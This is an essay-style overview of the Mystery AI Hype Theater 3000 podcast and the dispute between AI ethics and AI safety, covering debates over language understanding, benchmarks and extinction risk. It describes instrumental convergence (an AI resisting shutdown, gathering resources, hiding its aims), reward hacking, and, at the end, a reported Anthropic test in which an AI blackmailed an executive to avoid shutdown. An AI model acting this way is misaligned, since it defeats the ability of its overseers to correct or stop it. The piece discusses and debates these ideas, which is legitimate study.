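# Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

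## The podcast, its hosts and the two communities

*Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* is a podcast in which the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna critique public claims about artificial intelligence (AI). They began it as a live video stream in August 2022 and have released it as a podcast since 2023. They mostly criticize companies that sell AI and people who repeat those companies' claims, but they are equally critical of people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. This has made them prominent in a dispute between two groups that both want AI restrained. Researchers and advocates in AI ethics focus mainly on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Those in AI safety focus mainly on advanced AI that escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. Their most serious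 concern is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

### The hosts and the show

Bender is a professor at the University of Washington who works on computational linguistics. She told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, that she turned to the social effects of language technology around the start of 2017. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, she does not consider herself an AI researcher. Colleagues know her for the "Bender rule", her demand that researchers name the language they worked on, so that nobody assumes a result for English holds for every other language.

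Hanna first studied social media and social movements, then moved to the data sets behind AI and the people whose labour produces them. She is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. In 2023 she was writing a social history of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, from the perspective of the workers who labelled them.

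The show grew out of a group chat. Bender and Hanna got to know each other by joking on Twitter, and in 2020 Bender joined a weekly video call with Hanna and three other researchers who were already working together. The five wrote two papers, one on benchmarks (the standard tests by which developers compare AI systems) and one on training data. Afterwards they kept the chat open to roll their eyes at bad examples of AI hype. In 2022 Bender came across a blog post titled, as she recalled it, "Can machines learn how to behave?", and found so much wrong with it that writing a rebuttal, her usual method, seemed too tiring. She proposed mocking it in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, an American television comedy in which a man and his robot companions make fun of bad films as they watch them. Bender had never seen the programme, but Hanna had. Hanna taught herself to stream on Twitch,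 a live video site, partly during the first broadcast. They took three episodes to cover the post and had not planned to continue after that.

The format has stayed much the same. The hosts present a text or video, read from it aloud and interrupt to object or mock, often with a guest who knows the field. Episodes end with "Fresh AI Hell", a series of short items. Hanna introduces it with an improvised bit, sometimes sung, based on a surprise prompt from Bender. One item they showed Hendrix was a management consultant's post proposing the equation E = mc² + AI. In the 2026 episodes, the hosts often add a "palate cleanser", a piece of news they welcome, such as New York City's ban on AI in schools.

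Episodes run a little under an hour. The hosts streamed episode 89, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), on 16 November 2026 and published it on 24 November. By late 2025 DAIR's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* page listed over 230,000 downloads, or over 3,000 an episode. The audience is modest, and the hosts' standing rests at least as much on their research, newsletter and many press interviews as on the podcast. In 2023 Bender told Hendrix that she had met little pushback over the show but a lot over a 2021 paper.

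The podcast covers many subjects besides extinction. Bender and Hanna published eleven episodes of *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* between late June and late November 2026, and none of the episode summaries mentions extinction. The episodes' main subjects included AI coaches in football, unions in the technology industry, Indigenous languages, emergency medicine, layoffs, programmers' productivity and what governments should do when the AI bubble bursts. Two episodes dealt with announcements by technology executives that superhuman AI was near or already here, and episode 89 dealt partly with the AI safety movement's ties to the Democratic Party.

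In May 2025 the two hosts published a book, *The AI Con*, on how to resist the technology industry's hype. The excerpts from that summer listed in *Media*, Bender's public list of her writings and press coverage, cover a similar range of subjects: officials who hand their work to chatbots, the hidden labour behind AI, and the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people in all areas. In the headline of its review, *New Scientist* called the book a "one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble".

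### Two communities with separate origins

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on bias and fairness in algorithms, machine ethics, critical theory, and the social study of science and technology. The field's two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both date from 2018. Its research institutes include DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society. In an August 2023 opinion piece for Scientific American, Bender and Hanna described typical concerns of the field: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. People in this tradition tend to attribute such harms to the institutions that build and use a system, so they call for regulation and a say for those affected, and trust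 technical fixes less.

AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reasoned about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe how a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned these worries into an engineering agenda. It set out five problems:

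- how to stop a system from doing damage on the way to its goal;
- how to stop it from "reward hacking", that is, scoring well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted;
- how people can supervise work too large or too difficult for them to check in full;
- how a system can try out new actions without causing harm;
- how to keep it reliable in conditions that differ from its training.

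Much of this work is called alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The field also draws heavily on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then.

The two communities also differ in their institutions. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, which compares the two literatures, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety alone. They collected safety papers from an earlier survey and from a list of organisations that includes nonprofits, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There is less evidence about funding. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc writes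 that technology fortunes support AI safety while progressive philanthropy supports AI ethics, and that safety researchers often end up working for the companies they study. The second claim is consistent with the inclusion of AI companies on Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list. The claim about funders is too simple as a general rule, and some in AI safety dispute that their side has more money.

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly co-author papers within their own field, though many write about subjects from both. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their vocabulary, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined researchers in the same category. They left out preprints, the form in which much safety work circulates, so the figure covers only part of that field. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms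 from both vocabularies.

The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" themselves cause friction. Bristow and colleagues point out that a wrongful arrest is a safety matter for the person arrested, and that concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position.

### Stochastic Parrots and the departures from Google

The paper that brought Bender so much pushback is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It is about how big is too big for a language model, a program trained to predict which words come next in a text. Models were then growing very fast. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019, and its Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021.

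Bender and her co-authors began with environmental harm, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The figure was unusually high because the procedure included an automated search for the best model design, and they did not present it as typical. They were more concerned with who would be harmed, and asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to suffer the climate effects of ever larger models of English. They also argued that text scraped from the internet over-represents the people who dominate the internet, and that nobody can trace the prejudices in a collection too large to document. They coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. They recommended that developers weigh the costs first,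 collect only as much data as they can document, and imagine how a project might fail before building it.

By the time Bender presented the paper in March 2021, two of its four authors had left Google. Gebru had co-led the company's ethical AI team and was already well known for a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). Google had asked her to withdraw the paper, and both sides agree that this led to her departure in December 2020, but they disagree on whether she resigned. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru said that managers ended her employment at once over a message they called "inconsistent with the duties of a manager", while Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted. Margaret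 Mitchell, who appears on the paper under the name Shmargaret Shmitchell, left Google within a few months. UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) reported that both women said Google had fired them, for reasons that "remain unsettled".

These events still affect the dispute. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint among AI ethics researchers that companies penalised people for raising present harms but now spend heavily on the concerns of AI safety, or at least claim to take them seriously.

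### The pause letter

The wider public first noticed the division in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree. They also asked for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), now has 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping.

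The letter opens by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to humanity. The research it cites in support includes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the Stochastic Parrots paper. Stochastic Parrots had argued nearly the opposite, that people mistake fluent text for intelligence. Its four authors replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and said they had proposed these themselves in 2021. But they wrote that the recommendations were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* puts responsibility on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability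 and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have. Elon Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million. Data & Society endorsed the reply. In May, the ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023) that people who should be natural allies were attacking each other, and that this benefited the industry.

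### A schism, and a third side

In a 2023 essay titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", Bender objected that the word implies a single field that split, when AI ethics and AI safety had never been one field. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the first version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, cites the essay as a source for much harsher charges, including that the literature on existential risk contains nothing of value and has its roots in eugenics. The claim about eugenics is the argument behind TESCREAL, an acronym coined by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for a family of ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI.

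She seems to be right about the history. The two communities had different founders, disciplines and meeting places from the start. Roytburg and Miller describe a "schism", but their data begin in 2020 and show that the two groups were separate, not that they were once one.

Dividing the dispute into two camps also leaves out the AI enthusiasts both camps argue with. These enthusiasts, whom Bender and Hanna call boosters, promote AI as powerful and beneficial, and the most committed of them, the "accelerationists", want it developed faster. They form a third side, and any two of the three can find something to agree on against the other.

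The AI ethics and AI safety communities both believe that technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously and that governments should regulate them. Bristow and colleagues find that the two communities support many of the same policy proposals. Roytburg and Miller also count broad support for the pause proposed in 2023 as common ground, but this is hard to reconcile with the Stochastic Parrots reply to that proposal.

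Safety advocates and enthusiasts both believe that AI is already impressive and will become far more so. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Advocates and enthusiasts also tend to see the ethics critics as failing to recognize what the systems can do. Gebru has said that people call her and Bender "capability deniers".

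Ethics critics and many enthusiasts agree that AI is not about to escape human control and kill everyone, but for different reasons. The critics think the systems are much weaker than advertised, while the enthusiasts expect people to stay in charge of powerful ones.

Bender and Hanna sometimes write as if the tech industry and AI safety advocates were a single lobby. In their notes to episode 89, they complain that leading Democrats are deepening their ties with "the tech industry and 'AI safety' grifters".

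## Whether language models understand and do useful work

Bender and Hanna's view that AI is much weaker than advertised draws on an argument older than the podcast. In *Climbing towards NLU*, a 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. The hosts also claim that the systems do not work, and they do not always separate this from the claim about understanding. The two claims are different because a system can be useful without understanding anything, as a pocket calculator is.

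### The argument about form and meaning

Bender and Koller start from a standard idea in linguistics, that a language pairs forms with meanings. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning links a form to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, something a speaker may want to achieve by using e. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

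Expressions also have a conventional meaning, s, which stays the same across occasions. Each language has a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, that pairs expressions with their conventional meanings. Knowing s is only a first step towards i. Bender (2026) illustrated this with an example in a lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*. One person wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes, but then denies having recommended the umbrella. Both know what "yes" means but disagree about what the speaker meant by it.

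Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain expressions but no intents or conventional meanings, so it cannot learn M or C from them, and more text does not help. Bender told TIME that anyone who thinks a system can learn what is missing from its data is "expecting magic".

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and pretends to be B, and it handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it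 sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said to similar messages. This satisfies A only because she assumes that someone meant it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. She begs for advice, and the octopus can't give any. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model is never shown what any program does when it runs, and is then asked to run one. Bender and Koller admit that the test is ridiculous, and say that this is their point, because the training data contain no information about running programs.

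*Stochastic Parrots* applied this reasoning to much larger models. Its key passage, which Salvaggio (2026) goes through sentence by sentence, says that a language model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. This is why the hosts prefer to call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". On this view, fluent output is only form, and readers supply the meaning, as A did.

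### From meaning to usefulness

Bender and Koller still concluded that language models learn a reflection of meaning that is "very useful in applications". Their one prediction about behaviour was that the octopus would eventually give itself away, because people constantly have new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This prediction has held up badly. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and write working programs that nobody has written before.

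Bender made a stronger claim in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College. She said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers (The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*). This does not follow from the argument about meaning, because a system without access to meaning can still be right far more often than chance if the patterns in its training text match the facts well enough.

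In *The AI Con*, the hosts write that the products companies now sell as AI neither work for nor help the great majority of people alive today. Read as a whole, this is mainly a claim about who benefits. Bender accepts that some products do work. She has described spell-checkers as well-scoped uses of machine learning, and in a 2026 lecture she acknowledged that biologists have found protein-folding models useful. She objects to using a single label for such different things. In an encyclopedia-style article (Bender 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), she calls "AI" a marketing term for unrelated technologies, which lets sellers of chatbots benefit from the prestige of the others.

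The technologies are more closely related than she suggests. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, agrees with much of the book's case against the industry. But in *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (Raju, 2025), he points out that the protein-folding research that won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry drew on algorithms first developed for processing language. He finds it inexplicable that the book doesn't mention the prize.

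### Neurons, rewards and "in principle"

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote *"The AI Con" Con*, one of the harshest reviews of the book. The hosts call ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete" that links patterns of words. The blogger replies that human neurons also form concepts by association, so the same reasoning would show that people understand nothing.

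This is a good objection to the book's wording but a weaker one to the 2020 argument, which is about the learner's data and would apply to a brain as much as to a computer. Children have much more than text to learn from. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from television or radio. In her 2026 lecture, Bender also replies on moral grounds that comparing brains to computers dehumanizes people by underestimating the mind and overestimating the machine. As the blogger says of similar passages in the book, this does not show that brains and computers learn differently.

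The blogger's other main complaint, that the hosts ignore reinforcement learning, is more serious. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to score higher. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* describes how Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, a system for mathematics. AlphaProof made several attempts at each question, an automatic grader marked them, and the correct answers were used for further training. The marks provide information that was not in the original training text.

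Bender and Koller had already agreed that a learner able to interpret unit tests could conceivably learn what Java means, since it would have partial grounding. Unit tests are short programs that specify what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, and colleagues had pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes them. Bender and Koller said the same of systems trained on text together with photographs. Their conclusion therefore applies only to systems trained on form alone, and the leading models of 2026 are no longer trained that way. Scores and pictures may still provide only a limited kind of meaning, but showing that would require a new argument.

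Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer who usually defends *Stochastic Parrots*, thinks that human feedback connects a model to a person outside it without giving it anything of its own to say. Likewise, a live railway timetable makes a chatbot more practical, but the chatbot still receives the train's position as text. He finds it hardest to accept that the output reflects no model of the reader, because a whole industry adjusts that output to suit an imagined reader.

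Raju disputes the claim that language models have no model of the world. Chess players can record a game as a list of squares, such as "d2d4 d7d5", and developers can train a model to continue such lists. The model has no word for "pawn" or "queen". Raju argues that if it still keeps making legal moves, it has gained some understanding of chess, because there are far too many possible games to memorize. Researchers did this on a small scale with chess and then in more detail with the board game Othello, where they found a representation of the game inside the model.

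He extends the argument to language. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can form 100,000⁶, or 10³⁰, different sequences of six tokens, far more than all the sentences people have ever written. Bender and Koller had said that the octopus would fail because it would need to memorize infinitely many replies. Raju agrees that memorizing every reply is impossible, but he argues that since the models succeed, they must be doing something other than memorizing.

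The Othello result is strong evidence that predicting text can produce a model of whatever the text is about. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary language, because even a very large collection of text leaves out much of the world, whereas a list of Othello moves completely determines the board position. Bender and Koller also deny that internal representations count as meaning because, they argue, nothing connects those representations to things outside the system.

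That reply is open to an objection the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans makes in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He points to the words "in principle" in Bender and Koller's claim that language models cannot learn meaning. If the claim is true in principle, no improvement in the models could count against it, and he calls it more a philosophical definition than an empirical description. He adds that many people who repeat the phrase "stochastic parrot" believe they are talking about measured abilities.

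A passage in the 2020 paper supports him. Some researchers were training translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admitted that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. That position is coherent, but anyone who takes it on translation can also take it on programming or mathematics, and then the claim about meaning can't be used to predict what the systems will be able to do.

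### Episode 56 and *AI 2027*

In *AGI*, episode 56 of the podcast, Bender and Hanna (2025) discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that write code and uses them to speed up its own AI research until, during 2027, its systems surpass people at every task. In one of the two endings, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the developers slow down and keep control.

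The hosts called "AI 2027" science fiction. Bender objected to a footnote in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors invite doubters to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands", since the story is the same either way. She said it is not the same, because people who take the output at face value are in a very different situation from people who know it is synthetic text. This is true of readers, and a good reason to be careful with chatbots. But the scenario depends on whether the agents' code runs, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the agents.

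She then mocked the idea that the models are "clearly steps away from being able to do actual programming". In her view, this treats a computer science degree as a course in syntax that teaches nothing about testing or designing algorithms. Here she moves from an argument about form to a prediction about what the models will be able to do. Hanna was more cautious and granted that people were already using the systems to write code.

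*AI 2027* forecast that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. This benchmark gives a model bugs reported in real software projects and runs tests on its fixes. Bender read the figure aloud without disputing it. The forecast was too high for that date. In August 2025, Anthropic announced 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI announced 74.9% for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later passed the forecast figure, scoring 93.9%.

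Hanna doubted the scenario's estimates of computing power because, she said, Microsoft and other companies were already scaling back their data centres. But the boom continued, and Kagan-Kans later wrote of trillions invested and data centres "appearing around every corner".

### What a benchmark score measures

A score of 93.9% does not mean that a model can do 93.9% of a programmer's job. The hosts have worked for years on this problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Salvaggio recounts in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that when he wrote in 2026 that AI technology was advancing, Bender asked how he was measuring that "given the state of evaluations".

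Bender and Koller described how a test can mislead. The language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Other researchers then added altered items, each negating one piece of an original, so that particular words were no longer clues to the answer. BERT's performance fell to chance because it had learned to use those clues.

The same problem came up in March 2025, when Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots really understand. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) introduces him as lead author of an influential 2023 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". According to a commenter, lsy, in an online discussion of the event, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), Bubeck relied on examples of a model giving good answers when he asked it questions that he was fairly sure were not in its training data. The commenter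 considered most arguments on both sides anecdotal, including this one.

Examples like Bubeck's are weak evidence unless someone can check what was in the training data. Bender replied with a story about a museum of "everything in the whole wide world", from a children's book about the *Sesame Street* character Grover. She, Hanna and three colleagues took the title of their 2021 paper on benchmarks from the same book. They argued that no limited set of tasks can represent general ability, just as no museum can hold everything.

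In February 2026 OpenAI said that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) reports in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which made scores too high, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs, which made scores too low. Even a perfect version would only show that a repair passes certain tests. The people responsible for a project's code also want changes that are readable and fit the rest of the program.

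FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades code changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2, a later model than Mythos Preview, scored 49.1% on it, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. The gap between 93.9% and 49.1% supports the hosts' warning against treating passing the tests as doing the job, though it is not a precise measure of how much the older test overstated the models' ability, because the tasks differ in other ways too. It does not support the claim that the systems cannot program, since a model that could not program would score close to zero on FrontierCode.

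### Proofs, research tasks and the people behind them

Mathematics provides evidence that depends less on the choice of benchmark. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the theorem is stated correctly and the proof passes, the theorem is true, whether or not the system that wrote the proof understood it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by AI, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Because a long proof fails if a single step is wrong, "just by chance" cannot explain such a result, and a Magic 8 ball would never produce one.

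The evidence on routine work is more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents still failed to complete more than half of these tasks without help, so the hosts' doubts about reliability have some basis, but "does not work" is wrong as a general description of the technology. These figures don't test the book's narrower claim that AI does not help most people alive. Bentham's Bulldog answers that claim with an estimate that about 15% of the world uses AI, and adds that rockets are useful although most people never use one.

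*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) suggests describing systems by what people build or use them to do, and avoiding grand metaphors about thought. Under this rule, a program that people use to produce valid proofs is a proof-writing program, whether or not it understands them. Such descriptions can be favourable to the technology, though critics sometimes treat the rule as a way of belittling it.

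The hosts also complain that talk of what "AI" has done hides the people who made it possible. Bender's 2026 lecture lists people who label data, evaluate output and step in when a task is too hard for the machine. One of her examples is ChatGPT Health, for which OpenAI says it consulted 260 physicians, who annotated 600,000 model outputs. Raju adds the moderators who flag toxic output and the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia and shared their code. A section of the book is titled "AI Is Always People". Bentham's Bulldog objects that the section's evidence, human oversight of some self-driving cars, shows only that AI is sometimes people. The objection is fair if the title means that people secretly do the work, but not if it means that the systems depend on human work, as every language model does.

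The experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof similarly complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which it rests (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). They were concerned with scholarly credit, while the hosts are mostly concerned with pay and working conditions. Bubeck has been central to another dispute over credit, this time for work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he denies trying to deprive a colleague at Anthropic of recognition, and that the mathematicians give a different account. Such complaints, even when fully justified, do not make a proof less valid.

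The effect on jobs is harder to judge. The hosts write that AI will make people's jobs worse rather than replace them, but also that publishers use it in place of writers. Bentham's Bulldog sees a contradiction, since a useless product could not replace anyone. The claims are consistent if employers accept worse work because it is cheaper, though this defence weakens as the work improves. Raju expects some programmers to lose secure jobs because the systems are good at coding, and thinks the hosts underestimate the social damage because they underestimate the technology.

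Salvaggio argues that serious criticism of AI never depended on AI being useless. Someone who finds a coding agent helpful may still listen to concerns about hidden labour or environmental harm, and he considers it unnecessary and "extremely counter-productive" to insist first that the agent does not work. Bender was not persuaded. She said he seemed to be saying the systems could do something that she and her co-authors denied, and asked what it was. He answered that they generate text, code or images on request, and that the output is sometimes what people asked for.

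## Whether extinction risk is real and whether it distracts from present harms

In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong advocate of workers' rights, held a panel on the existential threat of AI with speakers including Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. Sanders compared the AI companies' work to a runaway train with no brakes and asked why governments had neither paused it nor agreed on a treaty. Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and stopped them to object in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, episode 78 of the podcast. Their guest, Maréchal, works on technology policy.

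Bender complained that Sanders began with something many scientists think possible and then treated it as already happening. Maréchal said that an overwhelming scientific consensus considers the idea "cuckoo". No such consensus exists. Sanders had cited Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both warn of extinction, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejects the warnings. Because the experts disagree, the arguments have to be judged one at a time.

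### Warnings as advertising

The hosts often argue that those who warn about AI and those who promote it share a belief in technology that does not exist. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) apply this argument to *The AI Doc*, a film for which Bender gave an interview. The director talks to people who predict disaster, then to enthusiasts, and finally to the heads of the AI companies. Muldowney and Bender write that the first two groups both imagine a technology that will arrive once someone has gathered enough computing power and data. They add that, according to Variety, the film impressed the companies' publicity staff. On this view, warnings that AI could end the world are good advertising because they imply that the product is very powerful.

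The two groups do share that belief, and companies can profit from it. This is a reason to check what executives say, but it doesn't make the belief false. One set of company warnings has since been partly tested. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI predicted a cyber disaster, and many people wondered if this was hype. In October, the discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, forced many sites offline for repairs. *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) later concluded that the danger was real, though it looked different from what people had imagined.

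The argument also fits executives better than it fits the speakers on Sanders's panel. Sanders wanted a pause and Tegmark wanted the companies to change course, which people promoting those companies would be unlikely to request. Researchers told Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the leading companies were too focused on racing each other while safety fell behind. Hashim and colleagues reported that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic had alarmed many safety advocates.

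Some AI enthusiasts also reject the warnings. In November 2025, Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, published an essay titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for resting on claims that no present evidence could refute. Bender and Hanna similarly write that extinction is an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. But Mechanize expects AI to become very powerful and wants it sooner, while Bender and Hanna call mass automation socially undesirable. Rejecting extinction risk therefore doesn't settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

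### Whether the danger depends on a definition

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna object that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition and that there is no solid evidence that current research is leading to it. They summarize the extinction scenario as machines becoming "sentient" enough to have their own interests. In episode 78, Maréchal called superintelligence "made up", and Bender said she thought it would never happen.

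Bentham's Bulldog replies in *"The AI Con" Con* that "explosion" is also hard to define precisely, yet explosions happen. The blogger also considers the summary misleading, because a machine without a conscious mind would still be dangerous if it were good at carrying out long-term plans that conflict with what people want.

The mathematician Olle Häggström sets out the fuller argument. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives it two premises:

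1. People can build a machine far better than any human at the mental tasks that matter for taking over the world, and can do so in the not-too-distant future.
2. Unless its makers take great care, the machine may have goals very different from human ones and put them first.

He argues that such a machine is possible because evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, and it would be bizarre if that search had found the best possible brain. The timing is much less certain. His second premise relies on two ideas from Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very clever system need not care about people. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. A system that is switched off can't finish its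 task, so a capable one will tend to resist being switched off, whatever the task is. By the same reasoning, it will tend to acquire resources and hide its aims from people who might interfere.

The objection about definitions is weak because none of these steps refers to consciousness, and "better at the tasks that matter for taking over" is vague but not meaningless. Häggström says the second premise is unproven but likely enough to take seriously.

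The hosts have a better objection to Tegmark's version of the case. He told Sanders to visit a zoo and ask whether the smartest species was the one in the cages. Hanna replied that intelligence is hard to quantify and that greater intelligence does not by itself lead a species to cage others, though humans seem to want to. Bender added that plenty of viruses and bacteria could wipe people out. She is right, but her example also helps the other side, because a virus can kill without being conscious or intelligent. Krueger's version relied less on intelligence. He pointed out that people have driven many species extinct without hating them, by destroying their habitat for some project.

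The hosts' doubts are most reasonable on timing. Krueger said that companies were trying to reach superintelligence within a couple of years, that it might take five, and that he would be surprised if it took twenty. Hanna laughed at the error bars, and a forecast this loose is hard to prove wrong. But doubters have made poor forecasts too. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes sceptics who said that AI would become powerful only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars of computing power, which companies then obtained by ordinary means. Hanna also dismissed Krueger's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all their code and are trying to automate their research. According to OpenAI's figures for October, its agents finished nearly half of the research tasks that take a person a few hours, which suggests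 that he was closer to the truth than she allowed.

### The blackmail test and the incidents of 2026

Tegmark cited an experiment by Anthropic as evidence for instrumental convergence. In his account, an AI learned that it would be shut down at five o'clock, found in the company's email that the chief executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to tell his wife unless he called off the shutdown. He said nobody had told it to blackmail anyone. Maréchal asked if there was any evidence that this had happened. Bender answered that Anthropic had done "some interactive fiction with Claude", and that this had produced a string of tokens roughly matching the story.

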